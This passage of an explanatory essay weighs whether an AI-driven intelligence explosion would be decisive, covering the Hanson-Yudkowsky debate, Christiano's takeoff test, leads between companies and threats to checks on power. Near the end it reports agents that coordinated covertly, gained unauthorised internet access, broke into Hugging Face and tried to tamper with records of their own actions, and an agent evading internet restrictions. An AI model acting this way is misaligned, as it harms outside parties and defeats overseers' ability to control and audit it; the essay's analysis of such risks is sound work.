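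Time horizons are also a poor guide to an explosion, because they could become infinite without one. Ord compares them to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that stopped making mistakes on METR's kind of task would have an infinite horizon, but its success rate would only have risen to 100 per cent. It might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience, and another system might solve far harder problems.

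The forecasts may differ more on when automation will happen than on its effects. Suppose that only full automation could triple the pace of AI progress, and that it would have a 60 per cent chance of doing so, as Davidson and Houlden's estimate roughly implies. The experts' 20 per cent chance of a tripling by 2029 would then imply about a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough to cause it, and the superforecasters' 8 per cent would imply about one in eight. Clark's 60 per cent chance of a system that can build its successor would imply a 36 per cent chance of a tripling, though not necessarily by 2029, since the acceleration would take time.

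## What would make an explosion decisive

An explosion that only made AI better at programming would transform the software industry but might change little else. People who expect a decisive explosion have two outcomes in mind. One is that AI quickly surpasses people in most fields. The other is that a single company, state or AI system gains a lead that no rival can contest. Bostrom called the second a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough strategic superiority to achieve complete world domination.

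AI could surpass people in most fields without giving anyone a decisive advantage. If five companies in three countries reached that point within weeks of one another, each might still be able to defend itself against the rest. Someone could also gain a decisive advantage while AI was still worse than people at most work. For example, a state whose AI excelled only at breaking into computers might disable its rivals' weapons and power grids.

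The first outcome would matter even if power stayed widely spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to quickly make a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what rights to give digital beings and who may claim resources in space.

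### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008, largely about whether one small project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps its best improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

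The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart foresaw much of what would make later office workers productive, yet the tools didn't make his own team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones. He thought these usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team that shuts itself off from that community loses most of them.

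Yudkowsky thought a few insights could be decisive if they concerned thinking itself. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA but differ enormously in ability. This suggests a threshold at which a mind becomes far more powerful once the last component is in place. He called the evidence only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for much complexity to evolve. If AI has a similar threshold, the first project to cross it could pull far ahead of rivals only slightly behind.

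Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when they need inputs from one another. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. Yudkowsky thought this speed and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

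### What has happened since 2008

AI's development has supported Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is general. One language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, but general learning from data has achieved far more. A few insights also proved very important, above all the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

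But Google's researchers published the design, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. Google therefore gained no lasting lead from the most important idea of the period, as Hanson's point about leaks would predict. AI companies also depend on outside chipmakers, investors and paying customers. Their progress has come from enormous training runs and a long series of smaller improvements, and capability scores have risen fairly steadily. Yudkowsky had suspected that a well-designed, medium-sized computer cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. He may still be right, but companies have needed huge data centres to train their best models.

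So far, Hanson has been closer to right about how the gains spread, and Yudkowsky about how much one system can learn to do. These results don't settle what would happen once AI does the research. A company's output would then become its next input much faster, which is the condition Yudkowsky added, and less information might leak, which is one of Hanson's conditions. Both changes would favour the leader. The leading companies already publish far fewer of their methods than they did in 2017, and Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, where outsiders may not see what those systems can do.

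### Christiano's test

A takeoff is the change from weak AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. According to AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

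Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense. A worse version of a powerful machine is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first, and it will already have large effects. The AI that could double world output in a year would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already transformed, and its owner would have well-equipped rivals. He considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies make each AI system as useful as they can.

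The word "slow" is misleading, as the blog post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with a simple calculation. Suppose AI and people can do the same work, so their outputs add up, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
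| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though growth rises from 2 to 100 per cent a year in only four years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would grow by only about half in the four years before it doubled in a single year, so the takeoff would count as fast.

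World output is an imperfect guide to either kind of decisiveness. Shops, hospitals and builders may take years to adopt AI that is already transforming weapons research. Yudkowsky has said he expects economic growth to stay ordinary until AI kills everyone, in which case the four-year doubling would never happen. A slow takeoff also doesn't rule out a single winner. The EA Forum entry lists an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, titled *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

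### What a lead of a few months is worth

If progress became ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its rival would lead by as much progress as now takes thirty months. Whether the gap grows beyond that depends on what the rival does.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its pace suddenly increases tenfold. The table shows its lead a year later, in months of progress at today's pace.

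| What the follower does | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|
| Continues at today's pace | 111 months |
| Speeds up in the same way, three months after the leader | 30 months |
| Copies everything the leader does, four months later | 40 months |

If the follower does not accelerate, it falls more than nine years behind. If it accelerates or copies the leader, the gap stops growing once the leader's pace is constant. The gap shrinks as the leader approaches the limits of what software can do, because the follower can keep improving after the leader slows. A temporary lead would be decisive only if the leader could use it to stop the follower from catching up.

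The four-month delay in the table comes from an Epoch AI estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed models. That figure describes a period of ordinary progress, when followers could study products on sale and learn from published research. If a leader kept its best model to itself for an extra three months, the delay might grow to seven months, which at the tenfold pace would equal seventy months of ordinary progress. Followers with fewer chips might also be unable to run or improve what they copied.

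Faster progress can widen a company's lead in efficiency even if its rival stays the same number of months behind. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold pace, the doubling time of software efficiency falls from 4.5 months to about two weeks. A company four months ahead starts with software less than twice as efficient as its rival's. Seventeen months later, it is still four months ahead, but its software is more than twenty times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency translates into research labour as the calculation assumes, the leader could run more than twenty times as many equally capable AI researchers as its rival on the same number of chips.

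Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power. But research progress is decisive only if it produces power that a rival can't resist. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't come to dominate the world. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, since the winner might have to be safe from both existing and future attacks. A country with nuclear missiles could still deter a leader with far better AI, unless the leader found a way to disable them.

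### Fast progress in code, slow progress elsewhere

A leader's advantage might also be confined to a few fields. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only the *narrow* capabilities that help AI to find better algorithms feed back into AI research, so the *broad* capabilities that raise output in the wider economy need not accelerate along with them. Broad capabilities grow according to

*growth of broad capability = passthrough × growth of algorithmic efficiency*

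where *passthrough* is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If passthrough falls fast enough, broad progress slows while software progress accelerates. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take twelve, nine and seven months, but raise broad capability by only 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Software is improving faster and faster, yet the growth of broad capability falls from about 0.8 per cent a month to less than 0.4.

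Passthrough could fall because broad abilities need data that arrive slowly, such as evidence on whether a drug works, a factory process is reliable or voters will accept a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly. They say a narrow acceleration could broaden if an advanced system, while trying to raise its scores, discovered algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning after deployment, since such algorithms would be useful almost everywhere.

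A narrow acceleration would delay the first kind of decisiveness, because AI would still lag behind people in many fields. Chan and colleagues think the delay could give society more time to respond. A narrow acceleration would offer less protection against a single winner, because breaking into computer systems is mostly coding work. Defenders can use AI too, but they still need people in ordinary organisations to approve and install fixes.

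Uneven progress can also favour attackers in fields other than computing. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each person. If AI becomes good at biology before companies have reliable safeguards against misuse, the attacker's advantage would be larger still.

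### Checks on power

Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion could severely weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. These checks work only while none of them can vastly outthink and outperform the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals that saw this coming might attack first, or threaten to, so the prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if no state gained one.

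Power could also become concentrated within a country. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, automation could remove a check on every government today, which is that it needs many people to cooperate. A leader who tries to seize power now needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If machines did that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, far fewer people could refuse.

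This argument describes a possibility, and Chan and colleagues have several reservations about it. Even AI that surpassed people in general might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. AI could also speed up work on safety and help institutions respond. The spread of capabilities to other companies and countries could preserve a balance of power, and advances in fields where defence is easier than attack could increase stability. These reservations are stronger against an overnight takeover than against a gradual one, in which a government automates its army and administration over several years and nobody reverses the change.

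### Many minds or one

In March 2026 James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas published *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* in *Science*. They expect the next explosion to come from many AI agents and people working together rather than from a single supreme mind. Their view is close to Hanson's picture of progress and to Chollet's claim that civilisation improves itself more than any individual brain does. It also fits current practice, since AI companies now assign research to teams of agents.

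If intelligence grows through cooperation among many different participants, a project that cuts itself off should fall behind, as Engelbart's did. But one company could own all the participants. Its automated laboratory might contain millions of agents that debate, specialise and check one another's work, all on the company's chips. Their variety could improve the research without giving anyone outside the company more power.

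A society of agents does not automatically restrain its members either. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to work on in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Cooperation made these agents harder to control, so a plural explosion would be safer only if some participants were able and willing to stop the others.

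### Whether people could interrupt it

AI companies have already interrupted training for safety reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of trial-and-error training until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that companies can stop training when they notice a problem, even at some commercial cost.

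These cases are weaker evidence about an explosion, because the companies had time to notice. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If progress were ten times faster, a one-week delay would allow as much progress as ten weeks do today. People might also understand less of what they saw, since they would have done less of the research themselves.

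The size of a company's lead affects whether it can pause and stay ahead. A two-week pause would leave a company with a four-month lead still in front, but would erase a two-week lead if rivals carried on. A small lead therefore makes domination less likely, but it also makes a company more likely to lose its lead by pausing voluntarily. An agreement that every leading company would pause could remove this risk, provided each could verify that the others had stopped.

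Local opposition has stopped some American data-centre projects. This restricts the supply of new chips, but it would not prevent a software-driven explosion on the chips that companies already have. To interrupt such an explosion, someone would have to stop particular work inside existing data centres. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to do this, along with tools to verify agreements and possible limits on how fast capabilities may rise. They say governments must prepare before an explosion begins, because progress during one would be faster than normal policymaking.

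The power to interrupt an explosion could help produce a single winner. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favours. If that company continued at ten times today's pace while its rivals stood still, it would be a further five years ahead after six months.
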